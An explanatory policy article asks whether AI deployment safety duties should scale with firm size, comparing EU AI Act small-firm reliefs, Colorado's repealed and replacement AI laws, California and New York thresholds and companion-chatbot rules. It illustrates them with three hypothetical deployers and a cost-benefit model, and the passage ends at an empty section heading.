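# Should AI deployment safety obligations scale with the size of the deploying firm?

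## Deployers, fine-tuning and what firm size means

AI deployment safety obligations are the legal duties of a firm that uses an AI system on customers, workers or the public. They include testing the system before launch, reporting accidents and paying for harm. Many of these firms did not build the model they use. A few large companies train language models at great expense, and a much larger and more varied group of firms deploys those models, sometimes after adapting them. Legislators therefore have to decide whether a company of six people owes the public the same care as a company of five thousand and, if not, which owes more.

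Laws tied duties to firm size before the EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. US workplace safety law, US environmental law and EU data protection law all contain size thresholds, measured by employees, turnover or something similar, above which a duty begins or grows. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, extending some of its concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

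### From provider to deployer

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists seven kinds of actor in the AI supply chain. Cloud companies rent out computing power, data companies supply text, and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train the models. Hubs such as Hugging Face host the models for download, other firms modify them, app stores distribute the results, and users use them. One company can have several of these roles.

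Two roles matter most for the question of firm size. The provider (or developer) builds a model or system and supplies it to others. The deployer puts a system to use on customers, workers or the public, whoever built it. Upstream means toward the firm that supplied the original model, and downstream means toward the firms that adapt or deploy it. Williams and her co-authors write mainly about "downstream developers", meaning anyone who modifies another actor's model. This group only partly overlaps with deployers. A shop that runs a chatbot unmodified is only a deployer, while a hobbyist who modifies a model and posts it online may never deploy anything. A small firm that adapts a model for its own customers is both a deployer and a downstream developer, and EU law can sometimes treat it as a provider too.

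Nobody has a good count of the firms that adapt existing AI models. Williams and colleagues wrote that there seemed to be thousands and that the number was growing fast. Their best indicator was the number of organisations using a Microsoft service that let customers modify OpenAI's models. It rose from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. The figures are old, but the reason for them still holds, because adapting a model takes far less capital than building one.

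Three hypothetical deployers differ in size and in whether they fine-tune. A six-person firm offers a companion chatbot with two million users. A group of clinics with 40 staff uses a triage assistant that reads a patient's description of symptoms and suggests how soon a clinician should see them. Both have fine-tuned a model that someone else built. A retailer with 5,000 employees has a chatbot that handles returns. It rents a standard model, does no fine-tuning, and puts its returns policy into the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

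### What fine-tuning is

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. Training compares the model's predictions with what actually came next in a text and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A provider repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to change how the model behaves.

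The clinic group's examples might be a few thousand old patient messages, each paired with the urgency a nurse gave it. After fine-tuning, the model sorts new messages into the clinic's own categories without a long explanation each time. The companion firm would use sample conversations in its character's voice.

Small firms do this because it is cheap and because providers won't do it for them. Williams and colleagues point out that providers lack both the capacity and the sector knowledge to adapt a model to every trade. They also cite a survey of such techniques by Davidson and colleagues, in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. One percent of a very large training bill is still a substantial sum, but a narrow job like the clinic's needs far less. The retailer's method, writing instructions for the model, is even cheaper and doesn't change the weights.

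A firm can fine-tune a model in two ways. With a hosted service, it uploads training examples to the provider, which runs the training, keeps the new weights on its own machines and answers the firm's queries over the internet. With open weights, the firm downloads the model and trains it on computers it owns or rents. The firm then has a complete copy of the model, and the provider has no practical way to see what happens to it.

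Whether a firm fine-tunes a model through a hosted service or downloads the weights determines who can carry out a safety duty. A hosted provider can screen the uploaded examples, filter the model's answers and cut off a customer who abuses the service. Once a firm has downloaded the weights, nobody upstream can do any of that. But the firm can then examine its modified model in ways that a firm querying a hosted one cannot, so it may be better placed to find and fix any problems its changes have caused. This matters in practice because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, reflects the same difference in its new ban on systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. Its preamble suggests that providers who keep effective control, for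 instance through a web interface, could follow up and report misuse. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether the release was open source.

Two six-person firms, one using a hosted service and the other running downloaded weights, are the same size by every legal measure, but only the one using the hosted service has a large company backing it.

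### What a safety duty can ask for

Proposals and statutes differ in detail, but most of what they ask of a deployer falls under a few heads:

- Testing before release. The firm tries the system on ordinary and hostile inputs before the public meets it. The clinic group could run several hundred old cases with known outcomes and count the emergencies that the assistant ranks as routine. Williams and her co-authors suggest, for firms that modify powerful models, a test for dangerous abilities that the original lacked.
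- Documentation, which is a written record of what the system is for, what data went into it and how it did in the tests.
- Monitoring and incident reporting. The firm watches how the system behaves in use and tells a regulator, and perhaps the upstream provider, when something goes badly wrong.
- Notice to users that they are dealing with a machine, and sometimes what it cannot do.
- Human review, so that a person checks an output before it takes effect or can overturn it afterwards.
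- Liability and fines. Liability means compensating the person harmed, and a fine goes to the state. Both arrive after the event and protect people beforehand only if the firm fears them.

Some of these duties require much more work as a business grows, while others do not. A technical file takes roughly as long to write for a thousand users as for a million, so it is mostly a fixed compliance cost, meaning a cost of obeying a rule that stays the same as output rises. The cost of human review grows with use, because twice as many triage messages need about twice as much nurse time. Relieving small firms of paperwork is therefore quite a different concession from relieving them of human review, even if both are called relief for small business.

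### Five ways to measure a firm

Legislators usually measure a firm's size by headcount, turnover (annual sales) or balance sheet total (the value of what the firm owns). For a deployer of AI, they could also count how many people use the system and how many decisions it makes or influences. Together, these two measures are close to what regulators call exposure, meaning how many people or decisions a system affects and how often.

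In a bakery or a machine shop, measures of firm size rise roughly together because serving more customers takes more workers. With software, a firm can serve more customers without adding workers. Suppose the clinic group's assistant handles 60,000 messages a year from 20,000 patients, and the retailer's chatbot settles 400,000 returns for 250,000 customers.

| | Companion firm | Clinic group | Retailer |
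|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 40 | 5,000 |
| People reached | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| People reached per employee | about 333,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Decisions made or steered in a year | none in the usual sense | 60,000 | 400,000 |
| A bad answer may mean | harm to a lonely or unwell user | a missed emergency | a wrong refund |

The retailer has by far the most employees, and the companion firm has very few. But the companion firm reaches the most people, eight times as many as the retailer. It ranks last by number of decisions, because a companion chatbot only talks and doesn't grant or refuse anything. None of these counts reflects the bottom row, where the clinic group has perhaps the most dangerous system of the three, even though it doesn't rank first on any measure of size.

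Turnover is no better a measure of reach. If one in fifty of the companion firm's two million users pays €5 a month, the firm takes in €2.4 million a year, less than many supermarkets. With advertising or investors' money, it could support the same number of users on almost no sales.

Headcount is a fair guide to how much compliance work a firm can do, because a firm of six cannot spare someone to run a safety office, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the firm can do. It is becoming less reliable even for compliance, since AI agents now do some of the work for which a firm would once have hired. Much of the argument about size thresholds comes from using one number to measure both.

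### SMEs and small mid-caps in EU law

Most EU laws that make concessions to small firms define them using the *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003*. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. Within that class, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet total of at most €10 million. A microenterprise has fewer than 10 staff and a turnover or balance sheet total of at most €2 million.

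The word "either" matters a great deal for AI firms. The European Commission made headcount the main test and added a financial test as a supplement. It did not rely on turnover alone because trading firms naturally sell more than manufacturers of the same standing, so a firm fails the financial test only if it exceeds both the turnover and balance sheet ceilings. The companion firm rents its computing power and owns little besides laptops. If its balance sheet is under €2 million, it remains a microenterprise whatever its turnover. Even if every one of its two million users paid €2 a month, its €48 million a year would still fall below the turnover ceiling for an SME.

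Under the same text, a firm's status changes only after it crosses a ceiling in two consecutive accounting periods, whereas a chatbot can attract its users in a few weeks. Ownership also affects a firm's size. If one company holds a majority of the votes in another, each counts all of the other's staff and finances as its own, and a stake of 25% or more generally adds a proportional share. A six-person subsidiary of the retailer would therefore be a large enterprise. As an exception, a venture capital fund can hold 25% or more of a start-up without ending the start-up's independent status, provided that the fund does not control it.

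The EU has recently recognised the small mid-cap enterprise (SMC), a category for firms that have outgrown SME status but are not yet large by European standards. There are now two sets of limits for it. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) sets the first at fewer than 750 staff and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million on the balance sheet, three times the SME figures. The agreed text of a separate package of amendments to other laws, in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), sets higher limits of 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million on the balance sheet, four times the SME figures.

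The lower limits apply to AI. The amended AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, uses the definition of an SMC in the Commission's annex, which has the 750 figure. Omnibus IV writes the higher numbers into other laws, but not into the AI Act. The package is also not yet law. The European Parliament passed the main regulation on 24 November 2026 by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*. Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026), which its research service updated three days later, says the package will take effect only after the Council formally adopts it.

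| Law | Test for relief above SME size | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | fewer than 750 staff, and turnover up to €150m or balance sheet up to €129m | in force since 27 July 2026 |
| GDPR, duty to keep records of data processing | fewer than 1,000 staff, no financial test | awaiting the Council |
| Batteries, checks on suppliers | turnover under €200m, no headcount test | awaiting the Council |
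| Share prospectuses | two of three: under 1,000 staff, turnover up to €200m, balance sheet up to €172m | awaiting the Council |

Once the package takes effect, a company with 900 employees and €180 million in sales will be a small mid-cap under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and a large enterprise under the AI Act, quite possibly for the same chatbot. The negotiators anticipated this inconsistency, and their text gives the Commission five years to survey the definitions in use and consider aligning them. The GDPR relief also depends on risk, so a firm must still keep records of any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, whatever its size.

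Whether the ceiling is set at 250 or 750 staff affects few companies. EUbusiness, a news site, puts the number of companies in Europe at 25.85 million, of which 24.2 million are microenterprises and only 43,420 have 250 staff or more. About 38,000 of those fall under the 750-person limit, which leaves some 5,400 companies, roughly one in 5,000, outside both classes. A concession to "SMEs and SMCs" therefore covers nearly all companies except the very largest. Those 5,400 companies may still serve most of the population, but these figures don't measure that.

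### Four positions

The case for lighter duties starts from fixed costs. If a technical file costs €20,000 to prepare (an invented figure), that is a noticeable share of the companion firm's €2.4 million but negligible in the retailer's accounts. The same rule then burdens smaller firms more and protects the incumbents who can afford to comply. The European Union reasons similarly in the July amendment. Its preamble describes small mid-caps as facing administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs. It also gives the extra burden on smaller enterprises as one ground for softening a duty to train staff in the use of AI. Lighter treatment can go as far as exempting a firm from a duty entirely.

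People who favour equal duties focus on the person affected. A patient whose stroke the triage assistant ranks as routine is no better off because the clinic group has only 40 staff, and the patient had no say in its size. On this view, a firm that cannot afford to test a medical tool should not offer one, just as a small restaurant may not skip refrigeration. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected to Omnibus IV on similar grounds, warning of a "massive erosion of data protection". The fixed-cost argument does not really answer this objection, because it addresses the rule's burden on the firm rather than the harm to the patient.

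A compromise with considerable support is to give small firms different duties that must achieve the same result. The amended AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which carry heavier duties because of their use, as in hiring or credit. Providers of these systems must run a quality management system in proportion to the size of their organisation, but must "in any event" respect the degree of rigour and level of protection that the Act requires, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. SMEs and small mid-caps may also submit their technical documentation on a simplified form. EUbusiness reports that some micro-enterprises want a similar approach, in which legislators set objectives and trust entrepreneurs to meet them in their own way. However, if the simplified form leaves out something that would have caught a fault, the small firm has in effect received a lighter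 duty.

The argument for heavier duties on small deployers gets less attention in legislatures, but it is a serious one. Small firms seldom employ anyone whose job is safety. They may know little about how the underlying model was trained, and so may not notice that their own fine-tuning has damaged it. A large retailer also has a brand to protect and assets that a court can seize. The six-person companion firm may be judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it causes, so the threat of a lawsuit may do little to make it careful. Where penalties after harm are a weak deterrent, regulators have to rely more on checks beforehand. For the companion firm, that could mean an outside test before launch. The retailer might reasonably be exempt from that test, since it has its own engineers and its own money at stake.

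## How current AI laws treat small deployers

The EU AI Act bases a firm's duties on its role and the AI system's purpose. Size matters little, though smaller firms can meet some of those duties in easier ways. Colorado's 2024 AI act went further by exempting deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its most expensive requirements, but the state repealed the act in 2026, before it took effect. California and New York use revenue thresholds, but only for the few companies that train the most powerful models.

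### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 26 of the AI Act lists the duties of a firm that deploys a high-risk system. The firm must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and ensure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the national authority. An employer must inform workers before using such a system on them. Deployers must generally also tell individuals when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

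None of these duties depends on size. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects of their AI use on fundamental rights, but this too depends on what the deployer does. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A lender with eight staff that uses AI for credit scoring therefore has to do the assessment, even though a retailer with 5,000 staff usually does not.

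No deployer has to obey Article 26 yet. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Union moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the amendment's preamble, the EU attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. As of December 2026, deployers have to follow the Act's bans, some transparency rules for chatbots and synthetic content, and a mild duty on staff training. Two new bans, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December.

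High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are also exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption benefits firms that launch early, whatever their size. The amendment does not specify whether retraining a model on newer data counts as a significant design change, so firms that fine-tune may not know whether they remain exempt.

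### When a deployer becomes a provider

The provider of a high-risk system has much more to do than the deployer. It needs a risk management process, controls on its training data, a technical file, a quality management system, an assessment of conformity before launch and a plan for monitoring afterwards. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all of this if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
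- substantially modifies a high-risk system, meaning that it makes a change which the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and which affects compliance or alters the system's purpose;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system without fine-tuning a model, and fine-tuning alone does not make it one. The retailer would become the provider of a high-risk hiring system if it rewrote the instructions behind its returns chatbot so that it ranked job applicants. The companion firm would not become a high-risk provider however often it fine-tuned its model, because the Act does not list companionship as a high-risk use.

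The 40-person clinic group very probably becomes a provider under the EU AI Act, because it turned a general-purpose model into a tool that sorts patients by urgency. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and EU medical device law also covers much of the software that informs treatment. The group would therefore owe a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. If it had bought a finished triage product and used it as instructed, it would owe only a deployer's duties.

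A firm in this position needs information that only the system's original provider has. In July, the European Union spelled out what the original provider must give a firm that takes over as provider: adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may well be enough, and a company selling a general-purpose chatbot has good reason to include one.

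Another paragraph of the same article is more useful to the small firm. It requires anyone who supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access they will give. Suppliers cannot opt out through their terms of use, and the exception for free open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. It is unclear, however, how a clinic group would get a written agreement from a company whose weights it downloaded.

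### The one-third compute test

Becoming the provider of a system is different from becoming the provider of the general-purpose model it is built on. Model providers have their own duties, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

Under an indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of it if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. A firm that exceeds the threshold has to provide documentation only for its modification. The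 July 2026 amendment contains no compute test of its own, so the test in the guidelines still applies.

A rough calculation shows how far the clinic group is from that line. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the clinic group starts with a model of 30 billion parameters that was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The group fine-tunes it on 5,000 old messages of 400 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 6 million tokens and about 10¹⁸ operations. If the group updates the whole model, the number of parameters is the same in both runs, so the ratio of operations is 6 million to 10 trillion, or less than one in a million.

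The group would need nearly 3 billion messages to reach a third, which would take about 46,000 years at 60,000 a year. Williams and colleagues give 1% of the original cost as a typical upper figure for fine-tuning, and even that would fall short by a factor of 33. In practice, the test almost completely exempts small fine-tuners from model duties, although size is not one of its criteria.

This result makes sense for documenting a model that someone else trained, but it is less reassuring as a safety test, since a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The clinic group's safety obligations come from the rules on high-risk systems. The companion firm runs no high-risk system, and neither set of rules requires it to test whether its fine-tuning damaged the model's safeguards.

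### What the July 2026 amendment gave small firms

The amendment contains several concessions based on firm size, and different firms qualify for each. A sandbox here is a supervised programme in which a firm develops and tests a system with the regulator before launch.

| Relief in the amended AI Act | SMEs | Small mid-caps | Firms that only deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on a simplified form | yes | yes | no |
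| Quality management in proportion to size | yes | yes | no |
| Simplified versions of some quality management elements | yes, if they have no partner or linked enterprises | no | no |
| Priority in the EU-level sandbox | yes | yes | rarely, if ever |
| Official guidance written with smaller firms in mind | yes | yes | yes |

The condition on partner and linked enterprises has odd effects. In July, the European Union extended the simplified quality management elements from microenterprises to all SMEs without such ties. The clinic group qualifies if it is one company with several sites, but not if each clinic is a separate company under a common parent, because the clinics are then linked enterprises, even with the same 40 people doing the same work. A start-up would normally lose the relief too if it sold a quarter of its shares to a large technology company rather than to a venture capital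 fund.

Sandbox priority is even less useful to a small firm that builds on another company's model. The new EU-level sandbox accepts systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The companion firm and the clinic group fit neither category, so they would have to apply to the national sandboxes, where SMEs already had priority under the original Act. Each member state now has until 2 August 2027 to get one running.

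The Act's relief for small firms goes mainly to providers. A small firm that only deploys AI gets advice, a template questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment, and gentler treatment when an authority sets a fine. This makes some sense, because the provider's file and quality system are the big fixed costs. But Article 26 itself makes no allowance for size. A company of six that buys a hiring tool must find someone competent to oversee it, just as a company of 5,000 must.

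As written, the reliefs do not lower the required level of safety. The simplified form must still contain the elements that the Act prescribes for every technical file, and an outside assessor must accept it. The Commission's guidelines on simplified quality management must preserve both the level of protection and the requirements for high-risk systems. A small provider must therefore meet the same standards of accuracy and human oversight as a large one, but may describe how it did so more briefly.

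The practical effect of simplification depends on documents that the amendment leaves the Commission to write. A simplified form could require either a one-line description of testing or the test results broken down by patient group. Quality management is even harder to separate from safety, because much of it is routine work, such as checking every update before release, that prevents accidents as well as recording them.

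The clearest cut in what the law requires applies to firms of every size. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amended version requires them to "take measures to support" AI literacy and adds that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The retailer benefits from this as much as the companion firm does. The delay of the high-risk rules also applies to all firms.

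### Colorado's small-firm exemption and its repeal

Colorado's first AI act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how automated systems treat people. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, including those on jobs, housing, credit and health care. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a deployer with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees could skip the risk management programme, the yearly impact assessment and the public statement on its website. It had to meet all of these conditions:

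- it did not use its own data to train the system;
- it used the system only as the developer had intended and disclosed;
- any continued learning by the system drew on data from other sources;
- it passed on to consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had supplied.

Deployers had to meet the conditions for as long as they used the system, so hiring a fiftieth employee would have ended the relief at once, without the delay built into the EU definition.

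These conditions make sense together because a small deployer could rely on the developer's assessment only while it used the system the developer had assessed. Once it trained the system on its own records, that assessment described a different product, and someone had to do a new one. The clinic group, with 40 staff, would have been small enough for the relief but would have lost it by fine-tuning on its own patient messages. On a literal reading, a firm of the same size that fine-tuned on data it had bought might have kept the relief, which is harder to defend.

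A deployer with the exemption still had to tell people about the system before a decision and explain an adverse decision afterwards. It also had to let them correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. If it discovered discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general. It also kept the general duty to use reasonable care against discrimination. Like the EU reliefs, the exemption covered planning and paperwork, but it removed those tasks rather than simplifying them.

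A later Colorado General Assembly bill, *Concerning artificial intelligence systems*, would have gone much further, but it did not become law. It would have exempted any business with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue from the entire act, including the duty of care and the notices to consumers. Meeting either threshold was enough, so a trading company with 200 staff and a billion dollars in sales would have been exempt. The bill had no condition about fine-tuning. It would also have limited the act to decisions on employment and public safety and postponed it to August 2027.

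Pressure on the 2024 act grew further in April 2026, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it and the US Department of Justice asked to join the case on xAI's side. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the replacement bill, shows that senators introduced it on 1 May, both chambers passed it (34 to 1 and 57 to 6), and the governor signed it on 14 May.

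The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology" whose output materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it drops the risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care in Colorado's earlier AI law. It keeps the notices, explanations and rights to correction and review.

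| Deployer's duty | 2024 act, 50 or more staff | 2024 act, under 50 and meeting the conditions | 2026 act, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | yes | yes | no |
| Risk management programme | yes | no | no |
| Yearly impact assessment | yes | no, but pass on the developer's | no |
| Public statement on website | yes | no | no |
| Notice before the decision | yes | yes | yes |
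| Explanation of an adverse decision | yes | yes | yes, within 30 days |
| Human review | on appeal, if technically feasible | on appeal, if technically feasible | on request, if commercially reasonable |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | yes | yes | no |

The last two columns are much alike. Colorado in effect took the duties it had designed for small deployers, dropped two more, and applied the rest to all deployers, which left little for a small-firm exemption to remove.

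The Colorado General Assembly's enrolled text of SB 26-189 has no exemption based on number of employees. It defines a deployer as any "person doing business in Colorado" that deploys a covered system, and its exclusions depend on sector and type of technology. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) reports that the small business exemption is gone, but LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) describes one for organisations with 40 or fewer employees and advises readers to check the figure against the enrolled bill.

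The law's wording may still help small firms a little. A deployer must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a firm of six could argue that it cannot keep a trained reviewer on hand. Until 2030, the attorney general must also usually give a firm 60 days to fix a curable violation before suing, which is more helpful to firms without lawyers on staff.

Fine-tuning affects a firm's duties less than it did in 2024. A firm that deliberately modifies a system so that the act covers it becomes a developer and takes on documentation duties. But a firm is not a developer if it develops a system for internal purposes and does not supply it to anyone else for decisions the act covers. A small employer that fine-tunes a model to screen its own applicants is therefore only a deployer and has no extra duties for changing the model.

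A small firm that sells such a tool has more obligations. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would create a category of "midstream developer" for companies that build other companies' covered technology into their own products. The draft's example is a company whose application uses third-party language models. A midstream developer would have to obtain the upstream developer's documentation, to the extent possible, and make it available to its customers. The upstream company may not have any documentation to provide, because a component maker does not count as a developer if it has no actual knowledge that its component is used in a covered system.

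The start date is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. LawFuel reported that the attorney general did not intend to enforce the new law until the rules were final, and that the court's stay on enforcement also applied to that law. The rules are due by 1 January.

### Revenue tests in California and New York

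California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. "Large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, which include reporting critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same $500 million threshold. The legislature first passed a version with a threshold based on spending on computing power, which the governor's negotiators replaced with the revenue threshold to match California's law.

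These tests determine which companies have greater obligations among those rich enough to train a frontier model. They don't cover deployers, whether small or large. The retailer could sell $2 billion of goods a year and still fall outside both statutes, because it has never trained a model of that scale.

Revenue is a poor guide to a deployer's reach, and it is also a poor guide to danger, since a start-up with almost no sales can train a frontier model on investors' money. California's law still covers such a company but gives it fewer duties. Fewer duties are easier to justify than a full exemption, because the company's model has already met the compute threshold, which picks out the models that worry legislators most.

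### Companion chatbots

The laws on companion chatbots have no such tiers. California's SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, and New York's law applies to anyone who operates or provides an AI companion there. Neither sets a minimum for employees, users or revenue. Both exclude ordinary customer service bots.

Colorado joined them on 29 May 2026, when its governor signed the Chatbot Safety Act (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). The act takes effect on the same day as the decision-making law. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* summarises the duties without mentioning any size test. Operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that the user is talking to AI, and protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence. They must also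 have protocols for suicide and self-harm and report to the attorney general every year.

Some of this work is demanding for a very small firm. The Colorado Department of Law's draft would require an "evidence-based method" for measuring suicidal thoughts to have been validated through empirical research, and it lists several clinical questionnaires that would qualify. A six-person firm can adopt an existing questionnaire, but adapting it to a chatbot with two million users and showing that it works there would take much longer.

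### The three firms under EU and Colorado law

Suppose all three firms serve customers in both places, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not cleared the clinic group's assistant as a medical device.

| | Companion firm (6 staff) | Clinic group (40 staff) | Retailer (5,000 staff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | transparency rules and bans; not high-risk | provider and deployer of a high-risk system, from 2027 or 2028 | transparency rules and bans; high-risk duties if it uses AI in hiring |
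| EU relief for size | little to relieve | simplified form; simplified quality management if it has no linked or partner companies | none |
| Colorado's 2024 act, had it taken effect | disclosure that the user is talking to AI | full deployer duties, because it trained on its own data | disclosure; full duties if it used AI in hiring |
| Colorado from January 2027 | Chatbot Safety Act in full | general notice to patients | nothing under the decision-making act for returns; notice, explanation and review in hiring |

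The clinic group's position changes the most. Under the 2024 act, it would have needed a risk programme and a yearly impact assessment. Colorado's 2026 act exempts health-care providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from nearly all of its requirements, except for decisions on employment and financial assistance. These providers must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they can include with their other notices. The exemption applies regardless of size, so a hospital chain with 20,000 staff also qualifies. The act also excludes FDA-regulated medical devices, on the assumption that another regulator oversees them.

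In the EU, the same group has the heaviest duties of the three. The reliefs will save it some paperwork, but it must still show that its assistant rarely mistakes an emergency for a routine case.

The companion firm has the most users, but the EU's AI Act requires very little of it. The firm must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, mark synthetic content and avoid banned practices, which include manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people where these cause significant harm. Colorado has a law written for this kind of product, and that law does not reduce the firm's obligations because it has only six employees.

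## What compliance costs small firms

Writing a technical file, validating a suicide-risk questionnaire or setting up a quality management system costs a firm money before it has served a single customer. The main argument for asking less of small deployers builds on this:

1. Part of the cost of obeying a safety rule is fixed, so it stays about the same however many people the firm serves.
2. A firm that serves fewer people therefore pays more for each of them.
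3. A rule that applies identically to every firm puts small firms at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with how careful they are.
4. Legislators should therefore ask less of small firms.

The second step is arithmetic, and the third is hard to dispute if the fixed cost is large. That cost varies from rule to rule, and researchers have struggled to measure it. The fourth step needs further argument, because a rule can cost a small firm a lot per customer and still prevent more harm than it costs.

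### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Call the fixed cost F, the extra compliance cost of each unit of output c, and the number of units q. A unit might be a user, a message or a decision. Then:

compliance cost per unit = F/q + c

Suppose the clinic group pays €60,000 a year for its technical file, quality system and tests, plus €0.50 a message for a nurse to spot-check the assistant's rankings. (These figures are invented, as are the other costs and harms in the worked examples below.) At 60,000 messages a year, the group pays €1.00 + €0.50 = €1.50 a message. A hospital network with the same duties and 3 million messages a year pays €0.02 + €0.50 = €0.52. The network's total bill is about 17 times larger, but it can undercut the clinic group by almost a euro a message without being any better at triage.

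The companion firm, however, has two million users, so the same €60,000 comes to three cents per user, and by this measure the firm isn't small. But it has only six people, and one of them might spend much of the year on the paperwork. Business groups usually measure burden in staff time or as a share of revenue. We can use those measures to judge whether a firm can bear a duty, but whether the duty is worth having depends on how many people it protects.

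### When an exemption is worthwhile

Two more quantities settle that. Let h be the harm, in euros, that the duty prevents per unit of output, counting only harm that the firm would not have prevented anyway. Let E be what it costs the state to supervise one firm. Regulating the firm is worthwhile if the harm prevented exceeds all the costs:

h·q > F + c·q + E

Subtracting c·q from both sides and dividing by (h − c) gives the cut-off:

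q* = (F + E)/(h − c)

A legislator who wants the most benefit for the money would exempt firms with output below q* and regulate those above it. If h is no larger than c, the duty costs more than the harm it prevents at every firm size, so no firm should have to comply.

For the clinic group, suppose the assistant ranks an emergency as routine once in 10,000 messages, each such mistake does €100,000 of harm, and the duty would prevent half of them. The duty would prevent €5 of harm per message on average. If supervision costs €15,000 a year, the cut-off is €75,000/€4.50, or about 17,000 messages. The group handles 60,000, so the duty is well worth its cost. The table shows the same calculation for the other two firms, with F and E unchanged.

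| | Companion firm | Clinic group | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 40 | 5,000 |
| Unit of output | one user for a year | one message | one return |
| Harm prevented per unit (h) | €1.00 | €5.00 | €0.10 |
| Running cost per unit (c) | €0.10 | €0.50 | €0.02 |
| Cut-off (q*) | about 83,000 | about 17,000 | about 940,000 |
| Actual output (q) | 2,000,000 | 60,000 | 400,000 |
| Is the duty worth its cost? | yes | yes | no |

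On these numbers, only the firm with 5,000 employees deserves an exemption. The formula does not include headcount, which for software is a poor proxy for q.

The cut-off also falls as the harm prevented per message rises. If the duty prevented only €1 of harm per triage message, the cut-off would be 150,000 messages and the clinic group would be exempt. At €2 the cut-off is 50,000, and at €20 it is below 4,000. A single threshold for all AI systems, even one based on users instead of staff, would therefore be too high for triage or too low for refunds.

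### What economists add to the formula

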